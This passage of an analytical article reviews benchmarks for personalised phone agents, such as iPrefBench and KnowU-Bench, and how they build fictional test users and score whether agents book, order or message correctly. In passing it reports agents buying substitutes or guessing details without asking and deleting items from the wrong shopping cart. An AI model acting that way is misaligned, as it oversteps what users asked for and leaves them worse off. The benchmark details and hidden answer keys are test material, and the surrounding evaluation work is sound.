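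Suppose a user has a weekly cycle with a starting weight of 0.2 and is three days into it. The lasting weight is $0.2+0.8\times\ln 4/\ln 8$, or about 0.73. If the temporary weight is 0.4, the probability of a lasting preference is about 0.65. The user would be more likely to want organic snacks, which they always like, than a Halloween costume, which they want only temporarily.

In a blind comparison, annotators preferred these instructions to ones from an unchanging profile for 72.5% of users, and had the opposite preference for 24.1%. This suggests that some variation makes the requests look more natural, but it doesn't show that anyone's interests follow a sine wave. Nie and colleagues accept that their fictional users may lack the inconsistency of real people.

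The table compares these sources of test users.

| Test user | Realism | Privacy | Repeatability | Certainty about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FingerTip 20K: 95 phone users | real needs, in unusually clear wording | needs consent and screening, and some risk remains | low, with commercial apps on a physical phone | the user's action is known, but the evidence may not point to it |
| APeB: shoppers | real choices between similar products | needs thorough anonymisation | high, with fixed product lists | the purchase is known, but stock and ranking may have affected it |
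| iOSWorld and iPrefBench: Jordan Avery | coherent but invented | no real person's records | high, with a fixed starting state | high, because the researchers control the evidence |
| MyPCBench: Michael Scott | invented life, requests adapted from real ones | fictional records, anonymised requests | high, with a fixed starting state | high, for the same reason |
| PSPA-Bench: 100 generated users | invented preferences that follow a formula | no real person's records | fixed instructions, but commercial apps on physical phones | high, but often because the instruction states the preference |

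### From 188 candidates to 130 tasks

Ning and colleagues reused Jordan's apps from iOSWorld and added a written activity history and a simulated user who answers questions. Coding agents drafted the profile that serves as the answer key. Its 92 entries cover 13 areas of Jordan's life, such as food, travel and money, and each lists the past events that support it. People then checked the entries against those events.

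Coding agents also wrote 188 candidate tasks, using the apps' code, Jordan's data and the fully specified tasks from iOSWorld. Eight reviewers then checked that each request sounded natural and was possible in the apps, and listed the details it left out.

The reviewers next decided where the agent should get each missing detail. In the request for the usual restaurant, Jordan's history had to show which restaurant was meant, through either a dominant pattern or an explicit fact. If the evidence was weak or mixed, the reviewers edited Jordan's data until the answer was clear. They made sure the history didn't reveal the intended time and party size, and wrote those values in the hidden note.

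Where possible, the correct values were chosen to differ from the app's defaults. If the booking form started at two people and Jordan wanted a table for two, an agent could pass without noticing that the party size was missing. If Jordan wanted a table for four, the agent would have to change the default to pass.

Finally, two other people carried out the tasks in the simulator to check that each was possible and that its rubric described the right result. The final set has 130 tasks, and 76 of them include at least one detail that only the user can supply. In 35 tasks, the agent has to apply evidence from one app in another, for example by using Jordan's restaurant ratings to choose where to book. Together, the tasks draw on 67 of the 92 profile entries.

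In iPrefBench, the default is usually wrong by design, which makes the benchmark good at detecting whether an agent noticed a gap in the request. But app designers tend to choose defaults that suit many people, so a real user who doesn't mention the party size may well want the default table for two. Accepting a default therefore probably causes trouble less often in everyday use than in the benchmark.

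### Editing the evidence until it is clear

A more serious objection is that the edits make Jordan's past clearer than many real people's histories. Suppose Jordan had booked one restaurant six times and another five times. If a reviewer added four bookings to the first, making the count ten to five, an agent that only counts bookings would now be right, but the test would no longer show whether it can recognise a close call.

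The argument for editing is that a wrong answer key makes a score meaningless. If the evidence favours one restaurant by only six to five, two careful reviewers might disagree about which one Jordan meant, and failing an agent for choosing the other would be almost arbitrary. A wrong choice when the margin is ten to five suggests that the agent missed or ignored the pattern.

This is a good defence for a test of whether agents can find a preference in a long history, but it is less convincing for a test of when they should ask. The same agent would probably do worse with a real person's records.

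Chen and colleagues made the histories in KnowU-Bench messier by adding about 25% more events, such as advertisements, scam messages and accidental taps. These events are irrelevant to the user's preferences and don't conflict with them. They test whether an agent can ignore clutter, which is easier than weighing two habits against each other.

Evaluators could keep the mixed evidence if they changed what counts as correct. If Jordan has visited one restaurant six times and another five times, they could pass an agent that asks which one Jordan wants and fail an agent that books either without asking. The correct answer would again be certain, even with Jordan's inconsistent habits. KnowU-Bench already does something similar in that the agent is supposed to ask which clothes the user dislikes.

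### Three planned complications

iPrefBench does include some conflict, in 34 of its 130 tasks. Ning and colleagues designed these tasks so that copying Jordan's usual choice would be a mistake or impossible.

In 11 tasks, the instruction overrides a habit, as the request for a premium car did in the previous section. Of the three types, these tasks have the most certain answers because the user has stated what they want.

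In another ten tasks, Jordan's preference has changed. For example, most of Jordan's past flights might have been in window seats, but all the recent ones in aisle seats. An agent that counted every flight would choose the window, but the correct answer is the aisle. To set up these tasks, the researchers add events to the activity history and change the records in the app to match, because an agent that checked the app would otherwise find evidence for the old preference. They also update the profile so that the simulated user and the judge expect the new preference.

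It's hard to say how many recent choices show that a user's preference has changed. Several months of aisle seats are fairly convincing, but two or three aisle bookings could just mean that the window seats had sold out. An agent that always copied the latest booking would pass the aisle-seat task without recognising any trend. To catch such an agent, a test needs other histories in which the latest booking was an exception and the old habit still holds.

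In the remaining 13 tasks, Jordan's preferred option is unavailable. The researchers might mark a product as out of stock or remove a restaurant's free tables. The agent should notice the problem, tell Jordan, and then follow Jordan's preference about alternatives, or stop if no substitute is acceptable. The answer key therefore has to include a second choice or a note that there isn't one. It also has to cover what the agent tells Jordan, since an agent could book an acceptable alternative without telling Jordan, who would then go to the wrong restaurant.

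After each of these tasks, the simulator restores Jordan's usual data, so Jordan can prefer the aisle in one task and the window in the next. This makes the tests easy to repeat in any order, but unsuitable for an agent that learns about Jordan from earlier tasks.

### Why one user is not enough

An agent can make the right choice for Jordan because it has learned about Jordan, or because Jordan wants what most people want. An agent that books the cheapest ride for everyone will look well personalised if Jordan likes cheap rides.

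Several users with different preferences make this much less likely. Suppose $n$ users give the same instruction $q$, and the correct result for user $u$ is $y(q,u)$. An agent that ignores who is asking gives everyone the same result, $a(q)$. If $n_r$ is the number of users for whom result $r$ is correct, the agent's success rate has an upper limit:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\mathbf{1}[a(q)=y(q,u)]\;\le\;\max_r \frac{n_r}{n}.$$

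If a test has only one user, an assistant that gives everyone the same result can score 100%, so even a perfect score doesn't show personalisation. With four users who all want different results, the most such an assistant can score is 25%, or 50% if two of them want the same result.

Researchers with only one test user can still remove that user's history and see what changes. When Ning and colleagues did this, Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right without the history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. The history clearly helped, but the model could have got the 35% by using sensible defaults, looking through the apps or asking the user. The comparison also can't show how the model would do for someone with unusual tastes.

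KnowU-Bench has four fictional users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Chen and colleagues used a language model to help write a profile for each, covering habits, preferences, priorities and contacts. A model then generated a log of past actions from each profile, and people reviewed the logs. The agent sees the log but never the profile, so it can't simply look up the user's favourite delivery app.

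Because the logs come from the profiles, the researchers know what each log should show, but the evidence can be unnaturally clear. In one entry, the test user, a researcher, ordered lunch, "confirming that the dish did not contain peanut oil". A real delivery app would record the dish and perhaps a note to the kitchen, but not what the customer was worried about.

All tasks without an instruction use the same situations for all four users, so the agent may need to act for one user and stay silent for another. Each template for personalised requests covers one to four users.

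Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores for the four users were fairly even, ranging from 71.7% to 79.4%. Seed 2.0 Pro scored 71.3% for the researcher but only 48.5% for the grandmother, who was the hardest user on average. The choice of test user therefore affects how the two models compare, since the gap between them was at most about eight points for the researcher and at least 23 points for the grandmother.

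Chen and colleagues take these differences as evidence that agents struggle to fit their decisions to different people. They may be right, but the four users' tasks weren't all the same, so the grandmother's may have been harder. Comparing only the templates that all four share would be fairer. One fictional grandmother also can't represent older people in general.

### The same request on different users' screens

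Users also differ in what their apps display, and this can affect an agent even when the request is clear. Park and colleagues first looked for this effect in FingerTip 20K. They tested six models on recordings from 83 of its users, and the models' success rate was 4.88 percentage points lower on screens that contained text unique to one user. But the users were also doing different tasks, which might explain the difference.

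Park and colleagues built a test in which the request stays the same and the apps' content changes from user to user. They took ten user profiles from an earlier benchmark for conversational assistants and filled ten simulated apps with content to suit each user's interests. A program ranks possible items by how closely they match those interests and puts the best matches in the user's lists, most of which have 20 items. For example, a keen gardener sees posts about gardening. The menus and buttons are the same for everyone.

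Each app has three types of task. The agent has to find either a common item, which all ten users have, or a personal item from the user's own content. The instruction either gives the item's visible title or describes it indirectly, as in "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". There are 120 tasks per user and 1,200 in total.

Six agents completed 50.0% of the tasks on average, ranging from 43.8% for the worst-served user to 53.1% for the best-served. The gap between users was 13.6 points for personal items and 6.9 points for common ones. The common items give the fairer comparison because only those tasks use exactly the same instruction for everyone. But with 360 attempts per user, chance could produce a good part of a gap that size among ten users.

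The researchers also counted how often an agent completed the same task for all ten users. These rates were much lower, between 16.7% and 25.8%. The most consistent agent, MAI-UI-8B, succeeded in 53.4% of its attempts but completed only 31 of the 120 tasks for every user. About half of its successes were therefore on tasks it failed for at least one other user. Some of this inconsistency could be ordinary variation between attempts, which the researchers could measure by repeating each task for the same user.

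Park and colleagues then divided the tasks into smaller goals to find where the agents went wrong. The agents' success rate on these goals was about 12 percentage points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that look the same for everyone. This comparison is a little unfair, because choosing one post from a long list is probably harder than tapping a standard button. But all six agents also did worse with personal items than with common items within the user-specific screens, a comparison that avoids most of that problem.

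A likely reason is that a gardener's list contains many similar gardening posts. In one failure, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling until the right one appeared. Test users therefore need plenty of realistic content unrelated to the answer. If Jordan's restaurant app contained only one seafood restaurant, finding the usual one would be too easy.

Training with more varied users also helped. Park and colleagues trained a model with rewards for succeeding on user-specific screens, which raised its success rate for ten unseen users from 55.1% to 64.5%. By the end of training, models trained with eight users did 9.7 points better than models trained with one.

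The agents in this study had no history to learn from, so the study can't show whether agents use what they know about a person. To test that, evaluators can keep the request and the screen the same and change only the history. Yang and colleagues tried this with APeB's shopping logs, and models did better with the user's own history than with shuffled or altered ones. For Jordan, evaluators could substitute a history with a different usual restaurant, and the agent's booking should change to match.

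## Scoring whether the task was done correctly for this user

An evaluator who knows which booking Jordan wanted can mark each attempt as right or wrong and report the success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. The success rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent that gets stuck on the booking form needs to get better at using apps, while one that completes the form for the wrong restaurant needs to make better use of what it knows about Jordan.

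PerPilot, PSPA-Bench, KnowU-Bench and iPrefBench all come with more detailed scores, but they divide up the work differently.

### Counting instructions at each stage

PerPilot fills in the personalised elements of a request and then passes the completed instruction to a separate agent that operates the phone. Wang and colleagues measure this process in four ways:

- Element perception accuracy is the share of instructions in which PerPilot correctly recognises the personalised elements.
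- Exploration accuracy is the share for which it obtains the missing information.
- Success rate is the share that the phone agent completes.
- The human intervention count is the number of times a person has to supply information.

Their best results, from 2025, came from combining two models. OpenAI's o4-mini recognised the personalised elements and decided where to look, and UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, did the tapping and typing. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of instructions out of 75.

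| Stage | Without human help | With human help |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised elements recognised | 65 | 65 |
| Missing information obtained | 55 | 65 |
| Instruction completed | 42 | 51 |

UI-TARS completed only nine instructions without PerPilot, so the improvement was large. But at least 14 of the 65 instructions with complete information still failed, so knowing what the user meant was often not enough. The choice of phone agent also made a big difference. Two other agents, MobileAgent-v2 and AppAgent, completed 37 and 35 instructions, again with o4-mini handling the personalised elements and people helping.

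Human help raised the number of simple instructions completed from 21 to 26 out of 32, and the number of instructions with several personalised elements in one app from 13 to 17 out of 21. For instructions that involved several apps, the number stayed at 8 out of 22. More information about the user made no difference there, so the remaining difficulty was probably in working across apps.

People intervened only six times, yet PerPilot obtained the information needed for ten more instructions. It probably reused some of the answers, since it saves each one in memory and 40 of the instructions mention a friend. The number of interventions therefore depends on how similar the instructions are. If reused, one wrong answer could also spoil many later tasks.

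The 51 instructions that UI-TARS completed with human help may not all be among the 65 whose personalised elements o4-mini recognised. Ten of the dataset's 75 instructions have no personalised element listed, which leaves exactly 65 that do. So o4-mini may have recognised every personalised element, although Wang and colleagues don't say so. UI-TARS could still complete the other ten. Its success rate on the 65 personalised instructions was therefore between 63% (41 of 65), if it completed all ten, and 78% (51 of 65), if it completed none of them. The nine instructions that UI-TARS completed without PerPilot were all simple, and most of them may have been requests like "call David" that have no personalised element to look up.

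Another weakness is that the dataset doesn't specify the right answers. For the word "friend", it records that a name is missing, but not which name is correct. PerPilot could find a friend's name, send the message and get full marks at every stage, even if the user meant somebody else.

### Counting the steps in each task

Nie and colleagues score each attempt against the task's graph, which contains fixed steps and flexible steps that depend on the user's preferences. A language model matches each of the agent's actions to a step in the graph, or to none.

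A graph can contain several valid routes, so the agent is scored against the one with the most matched steps. Ties go to the route with more completed flexible steps, then to the shorter route, then to the one the agent began first. Otherwise, an agent that searched by keyword could lose marks for skipping the steps of a route that used filters.

There are two scores. APR is the average share of all steps completed, and PPR is the average share of flexible steps completed. For $N$ tasks, let $n_i$ be the number of steps on the chosen route for task $i$ and $c_i$ the number completed. With a superscript for flexible steps, the formulas are

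$$\text{APR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n_i},\qquad \text{PPR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i^{\text{flex}}}{n_i^{\text{flex}}}.$$

The benchmark's dining checklist has six steps on its keyword route. Suppose one agent completes every step except looking at the recommended dishes. Another sets no search conditions, but taps a restaurant that happens to be on the screen, opens its page and looks at the dishes.

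| Step | Type | Agent that stops early | Agent that skips the search conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the app | flexible | done | done |
| Enter the search page | fixed | done | done |
| Set the search conditions | flexible | done | not done |
| Select a restaurant | flexible | done | no credit |
| Open the restaurant's page | fixed | done | no credit |
| Look at the recommended dishes | fixed | not done | no credit |
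| Share of all steps | | 5/6 | 2/6 |
| Share of flexible steps | | 3/3 | 1/3 |

The agent that skipped the search conditions gets no credit for the last three steps because the grading prompt doesn't count a step that depends on an earlier one the agent didn't complete. This seems reasonable here, since a restaurant picked without any conditions would suit the user only by luck. But the rule also makes the score depend on where a mistake happens, because an error near the start can lose the agent most of the marks and an error at the end loses it only one step.

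The agent that stopped early gets full marks for the flexible steps, although it didn't finish the task. Opening the app also counts as a flexible step, presumably because people prefer different apps. However, the published dining templates name the app in the instruction, so an agent could earn a third of the marks for personalisation just by opening that app.

Mobile-Agent E, which has several cooperating parts, was the best agent overall. It completed 69.5% of all steps in the least complex tasks, 54.6% in tasks of medium complexity and 46.8% in the most complex ones. It completed 62.1%, 53.9% and 43.5% of the flexible steps, respectively. A much simpler agent with a reasoning model did slightly better on the flexible steps in the least complex tasks, at 62.4%. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, so current agents would probably do better.

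The more accurate agent also cost more. In the most complex tasks, Mobile-Agent E cost $1.69 per task. AppAgent cost $0.50 and completed 40.2% of the flexible steps, about three percentage points less than Mobile-Agent E.

PPR seems to measure mainly whether an agent can read and operate the screen, as one would expect when the instructions already state the user's preferences. If it measured knowledge of the user, some agents should do well on ordinary steps but badly on flexible ones. Instead, every agent's scores on the two kinds of step were within eight percentage points of each other at every level of complexity. The basic model, working from screenshots alone, completed none of the flexible steps in the least complex tasks. Its score rose to 58.6% when it received a text description of the items on the screen instead, although the description contained nothing new about the user's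 preferences.

Counting completed steps is still useful for diagnosing failures, because it shows whether agents tend to fail at the search page or at the final selection, which a success rate can't show. But an agent can complete a step and still make the wrong choice, so the evaluator also has to compare the agent's choice with what the user wanted.

### Combining rules with a judge

Code can easily check some personal requirements, such as whether a message went to the right number. It's much harder to write code that checks whether the message sounds like Lucas, the student who wants to ask his mother for money in a casual style.

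Chen and colleagues score tasks with both code and an LLM judge. The code checks facts such as the recipient of a message, the settings of an alarm or the contents of an order. They modified the shopping and food delivery apps to send the details of each completed order to the testing software. The judge uses a weighted list of criteria for each task to assess things such as tone, trade-offs between preferences and the quality of the agent's questions. For Lucas's message, the judge should give 1 for a perfect match with his style, 0.5 for one that is noticeably off, and 0 if the message is formal or the agent phones his mother instead.

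For task $i$, let $R_i$ be the score from the rules and $J_i$ the score from the judge. A weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 combines them:

$$S_i=\lambda_i R_i+(1-\lambda_i)J_i.$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ is 1 if rules alone can score the task and 0 if scoring it is purely a matter of judgement. For tasks in between, which include many personalised ones, the paper's description contradicts its formula. Chen and colleagues write that they set $\lambda_i$ in proportion to the share of requirements that depend on preferences, so that tasks with more of these requirements give more weight to the judge. In their formula, however, a larger $\lambda_i$ gives more weight to the rules. The appendix lists no values of $\lambda_i$ that would show which is correct.

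They probably meant that $\lambda_i$ falls as the share of preference requirements rises. Suppose three-quarters of a task's requirements depend on preferences, and the agent scores 1 on the rules and 0.5 from the judge. The combined score is 0.875 if $\lambda_i$ is 0.75, as the text literally implies, but 0.625 if $\lambda_i$ is 0.25, as they probably intended.

This uncertainty affects the average scores much more than the success rates. An attempt succeeds only if its combined score is above 0.99, so both parts usually have to be almost perfect. If the rule score is 1, the judge's score must exceed 0.96 when $\lambda_i$ is 0.75 and about 0.987 when it is 0.25, so an attempt with a judge's score of 0.5 fails in both cases.

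The strict threshold also explains a result that looks odd at first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average score of 0.789 on the 86 personalised tasks but succeeded in only 44.2% of them, or 38 tasks. If each success counts as 1 and $x$ is the average score of the failures, then

$$0.789 = 0.442\times 1 + 0.558\times x,$$

which gives $x\approx 0.62$. The typical failure was therefore a long way from a complete miss.

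On their project page, Chen and colleagues plausibly interpret the gap as evidence that agents can satisfy some of a user's preferences but often fail to satisfy all of them at once. But the score also includes ordinary requirements, and its weights vary between tasks, so an average of 0.789 doesn't mean that Claude got 79% of the preferences right.

The average score and the success rate can even rank models differently, as these results from the harder half of the personalised tasks show.

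| Model | Success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 0.80 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.9% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.9% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9.5% | 0.60 |

Gemini's average score was close to Claude's, but Gemini succeeded less than half as often. Qwen's average was slightly higher than Seed's, but its success rate was about a third of Seed's. By the same calculation as before, Gemini's failures averaged about 0.68, so many of them may have been near misses. That is useful to a developer, because a small improvement could turn many of those failures into successes. For a user who wants the right lunch, the success rate is probably the better guide.

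A single combined score might not distinguish an agent that misjudges what the user likes from one that gets this right but fails for an unrelated reason. In one failed attempt, the user wanted a case of their favourite cola sent to work, and the agent found the right drink. A case contains 24 cans, so the agent tapped 24 times on the button that increases the quantity, as if it had to add each can separately. It ran out of steps before it could pay.

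### Marking the operation and the choices separately

In iPrefBench, Ning and colleagues score whether the assistant completed the action separately from whether it met the user's preferences. Each task has a rubric with two types of criteria. Action-completion criteria cover what any user would need, such as whether a restaurant reservation exists. Personalisation criteria cover the choices that depend on the user, and each is labelled either inferable from the history or ask-only, meaning the assistant can learn the answer only by asking.

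Suppose Jordan asks an agent to book the usual restaurant for tomorrow, wanting a table for four at half past seven. The agent finds the right restaurant in the history but guesses seven o'clock and two people. It scores 1/1 for action because it made a reservation, and 1/3 for personalisation because it got the restaurant right but not the time or party size. The task is a failure because success requires passing every criterion.

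For task $t$, let $A_t$ and $P_t$ be the numbers of action and personalisation criteria, and let $a_t$ and $p_t$ be the numbers that the agent passes. Over $N$ tasks, the scores are

$$\text{Action}=\frac1N\sum_t\frac{a_t}{A_t},\qquad \text{Personalisation}=\frac1N\sum_t\frac{p_t}{P_t},$$

$$\text{Success}=\frac1N\sum_t\mathbf{1}[a_t=A_t \text{ and } p_t=P_t].$$

The LLM judge marks each criterion separately and passes it only if the screenshots and actions clearly show that it was met. The judge has to follow the wording of the criterion even if the user's original request seems to call for more or less. This makes the marking more consistent, but it also means that a badly worded criterion leads to a wrong mark.

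The results for seven agents, published in October 2026, are as follows. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Success | Action | Personalisation | Inferable details | Ask-only details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 76.3 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 40.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 63.9 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
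| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 58.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 55.1 | 67.5 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 29.4 |

Every agent was much better at performing operations than at making the right choices for Jordan. Claude Opus 5 passed 91.6% of the action criteria and 69.4% of the personalisation criteria, and fully succeeded in 62 of the 130 tasks. The agents also did worse on ask-only details than on inferable ones. The gap was largest for Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 46 percentage points. The main reason, which the next section examines, is that the agents rarely asked Jordan anything.

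Opus passed 91.6% of action criteria and 69.4% of personalisation criteria but failed more than half of its tasks, partly because each task had several criteria it could fail. An average task has about two action criteria and three personalisation criteria. If Opus had passed each of them independently at its average rates, it would have succeeded in only about $0.916^2\times0.694^3$, or 28%, of such tasks. Its actual success rate was much higher, so its mistakes must have clustered in certain tasks.

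The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare success rates between benchmarks. If one rubric has two criteria per task and another has five, the same agent will usually have a lower success rate on the longer one. The similar rates for Claude Opus 5 on iPrefBench (47.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on KnowU-Bench (44.2%) therefore don't show that the two models are about equally good at personalisation.

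Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 had the same success rate, but Kimi scored about seven percentage points higher on carrying out operations and three points higher on personalisation. Kimi must therefore have met more of the criteria, on average, in the tasks it failed.

Separate action scores also help evaluators recognise when a personalisation score is meaningless. Ning and colleagues tried to test MAI-UI-8B, a small model that was the most consistent agent in the study by Park and colleagues. When given Jordan's full history, the model often produced commands that the software couldn't read, and it passed only 16.9% of the action criteria. Ning and colleagues left it out of the comparison because its personalisation score would have reflected these failures rather than its understanding of Jordan.

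The separation is incomplete, even for the better agents. An agent that never reaches the booking form can't choose the right time, so operating errors can also lower the personalisation score. This was probably a minor problem for the agents in the table. Ning and colleagues found at least one personalisation error in 89% of the 79 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 failed.

### When the usual choice is wrong

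In the iPrefBench tasks where the request overrode a habit or Jordan's preference had changed, the agents' average personalisation scores were lower than on the whole benchmark, though their action scores didn't fall as much. The agents could still operate the apps, but they were more likely to make the wrong choice for Jordan. Agents that rely too heavily on the most common choice in a person's history would make this kind of mistake.

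When Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, however, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions, and every agent did better on ask-only details than on the benchmark as a whole. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents respond more readily to an obstacle on the screen than to uncertainty they have to notice for themselves. An agent can see from an "out of stock" label that the plan has failed, but nothing on a booking form already filled in for two people shows that the number might be wrong.

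Agents still handled some of these obstacles badly. In one task, Jordan wanted the ribeye steak from a past Costco order, but the shop no longer had it. Jordan would have accepted a New York strip steak from another familiar store, but this was only in the hidden note. The agent ran ten different searches for the ribeye, including "beef" and the shop's own brand name, and went through the meat and seafood section twice. In other tasks, agents bought a substitute without asking or skipped the missing item.

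These findings are suggestive, but each type of complication has only 10 to 13 tasks, so one task changes that type's success rate by eight to ten percentage points. Each type also uses different tasks, so those in which Jordan's preference had changed may have been harder for other reasons.

A better comparison would be to run each task with and without its complication. For example, the agent could book a flight once with a history in which the user always chooses window seats, and again with a history in which the user switches to aisle seats. Any difference in results beyond normal variation between runs would come from the change in preference. The simulator can already switch between the two histories, so this would mostly require extra runs.

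### One booking under four scoring methods

The scoring methods are easiest to compare when they all grade the same attempt. In this example, the agent books Jordan's usual restaurant but guesses seven o'clock and a party of two, when Jordan wanted half past seven and a party of four. None of the four benchmarks has published scores for this exact attempt, so the results below are inferred from their methods.

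| Method | Probable score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stages, by Wang and colleagues | success with no human intervention | "my usual restaurant" is the only personalised element |
| Steps, by Nie and colleagues | all steps completed | the agent chose a restaurant, a time and a party size, and the grader has no profile to compare them with |
| Rules and a judge, by Chen and colleagues | failure with partial credit, such as 0.75 | the rules confirm the booking, but the judge marks down the details |
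| Two-part rubric, by Ning and colleagues | action 1/1, personalisation 1/3, failure | the time and party size each have a criterion |

The figure of 0.75 assumes equal weights, a rule score of 1 and a judge's score of 0.5. Different assumptions would change the partial credit but not the failure. For the graph of steps, the table assumes the researchers included a step for each of the three choices and left the values of those choices out of the instruction.

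This is a bad booking for Jordan because four people would arrive half an hour late for a table for two. The methods that count stages and steps would still give it a full score. They can show where an agent got stuck, but they can't detect a wrong value unless someone has recorded the correct one.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose instead that Jordan did want a table for two at seven. The agent behaves as before, without asking anything, and every method records a complete success. An agent that asked Jordan about both details would get the same completion score.

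Lucky guesses seem to be fairly common. On iPrefBench, Kimi K3 passed 39.3% of the criteria for details it could learn only by asking the user, but its questions covered only 15.9% of those details. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of how often it was right without asking. Still, many of its correct answers must have come from guesses or defaults, even though Ning and colleagues chose values that differed from the apps' defaults wherever they could.

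Running the task several times with different answers in the hidden note can expose a guess. Jordan might want a table for four in one run, three in another and six in a third. The request and the history would stay the same, so an agent that always guessed four would be right only once, while one that asked could be right every time. If $k$ party sizes are used equally often, an agent that never asks can't be right in more than $1/k$ of the runs on average.

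### Credit for partial matches

Partial credit creates a different problem, because the importance of a mistake depends on the task. iPrefBench gives every personalisation criterion within a task the same weight, so an agent loses as many marks for getting the seating wrong as for getting the party size wrong, although most diners would care much more about the party size.

Aiden, the researcher in KnowU-Bench who avoids peanuts, is a more serious example. A rubric for his lunch might give equal weight to four criteria, covering peanuts, price, delivery app and payment method. An agent that ordered a cheap dish with peanuts through the right app and paid the right way would score 75% for personalisation, the same as an agent that ordered a safe and otherwise correct lunch through the wrong app.

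The success rate has the opposite weakness, since it counts both lunches as complete failures. KnowU-Bench allows different weights within a rubric, which helps, but a weighted average can still give a decent score to a lunch that Aiden shouldn't eat. Evaluators could instead mark certain criteria as essential and give no credit for personalisation if the agent fails any of them.

Some mistakes leave the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing, as when the KnowU-Bench agent deleted expensive clothes from the cart in the wrong shopping app. Chen and colleagues classify this as a partial match because the agent understood what to remove. But the clothes in the right cart are still there, and the other cart has lost items the user may have wanted to keep.

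None of the four scoring methods can give an attempt less than zero, so this agent can't score worse than one that never opened an app. Evaluators could add criteria for actions the agent must not take, such as removing anything from another cart. KnowU-Bench already has such rules for agents that go ahead after the user has refused.

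## Scoring when the agent asks, guesses or acts unprompted

An agent that gets a booking right through a lucky guess receives the same completion score as one that asks a well-placed question. So does an agent that gets it right by asking Jordan about every field on the form, which leaves Jordan with much of the work. Evaluators have to score the conversation as well as the booking to tell these agents apart.

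### Recall and precision

Ning and colleagues score an agent's questions with two measures. Recall is the share of ask-only details, the ones only the user can supply, that the agent obtained by asking. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that obtained a new ask-only detail. For task $t$, let $U_t^{\text{ask}}$ be the set of ask-only details, $Q_t$ the list of requests the agent made, and $E_t$ the set of different ask-only details that those requests covered. Then

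$$\text{Recall}=\frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |U_t^{\text{ask}}|},\qquad \text{Precision}=\frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |Q_t|}.$$

An LLM judge first splits the agent's messages into single requests. "What time, and for how many people?" counts as two requests, but "Bar or table?" counts as one because it concerns a single decision. A repeated request counts again.

For the usual restaurant, the time and the party size are ask-only. An agent that asks Jordan for the restaurant, the time and the party size has a recall of 2/2, but its precision is 2/3 because the history already shows which restaurant Jordan means. If it asks for the time again, its precision falls to 2/4. An agent that asks nothing has a recall of 0/2, and its precision is undefined because it made no requests.

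The sums run over the whole benchmark before the division, so tasks where the agent asks nothing don't affect precision. An agent that asked one good question in 130 tasks would have a precision of 100% and a recall below 1%, so precision means little without recall. The benchmark also has 54 tasks with no ask-only details, where any question lowers precision and can't raise recall.

Neither measure shows whether the agent used the answer. An agent that asked for the party size, was told "four" and booked for two would still get credit for asking, and only the completion score would reveal the mistake.

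### How little the agents asked

The agents sent the user between 0.08 and 0.35 messages per task, although the average task had about 0.9 details they could learn only by asking. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at about 44% (Ning and colleagues give both 44.2% and 44.3%). Precision ranged from 60% to 77%.

The published percentages fit a total of 113 ask-only details, so the numbers behind them can be worked out. The second and third columns of figures in the table are inferred this way.

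| Model | Messages | Requests | Ask-only details obtained | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 76 | 50 | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 48 | 29 | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 34 | 48 | 29 | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 35 | 27 | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 34 | 24 | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 24 | 18 | 15.9% | 75.0% |
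| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 11 | 17 | 12 | 10.6% | 70.6% |

The differences in precision are based on few requests. Kimi made 24, six of them unnecessary, for a precision of 75.0%. Three more unnecessary requests would have lowered that to 67%. The differences in recall are more reliable because every agent faced the same 113 details. Even Opus did not ask about 63 of them.

The agents' instructions told them to work out missing details from the user's history first, and to "ask or confirm instead of guessing" if a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it. When the agents did ask, Ning and colleagues had a judge check whether the message was specific, whether the user could answer it, and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. Overall scores were high, between 94% and 100%. The most common fault was asking about something like colour without listing the colours in stock, which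 left the user to look them up. The main problem was therefore that the agents didn't notice when they needed to ask, or noticed and went ahead anyway.

### Four ways to get a detail wrong

To tell these possibilities apart, Ning and colleagues read all 175 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They sorted the personalisation errors by where the agent should have got the missing detail and whether it had recognised that there was a choice to make.

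| | The agent never considers the choice | The agent considers it and gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user can supply the detail | silent default | silent guess |
| The history contains the detail | missed inference | wrong inference |

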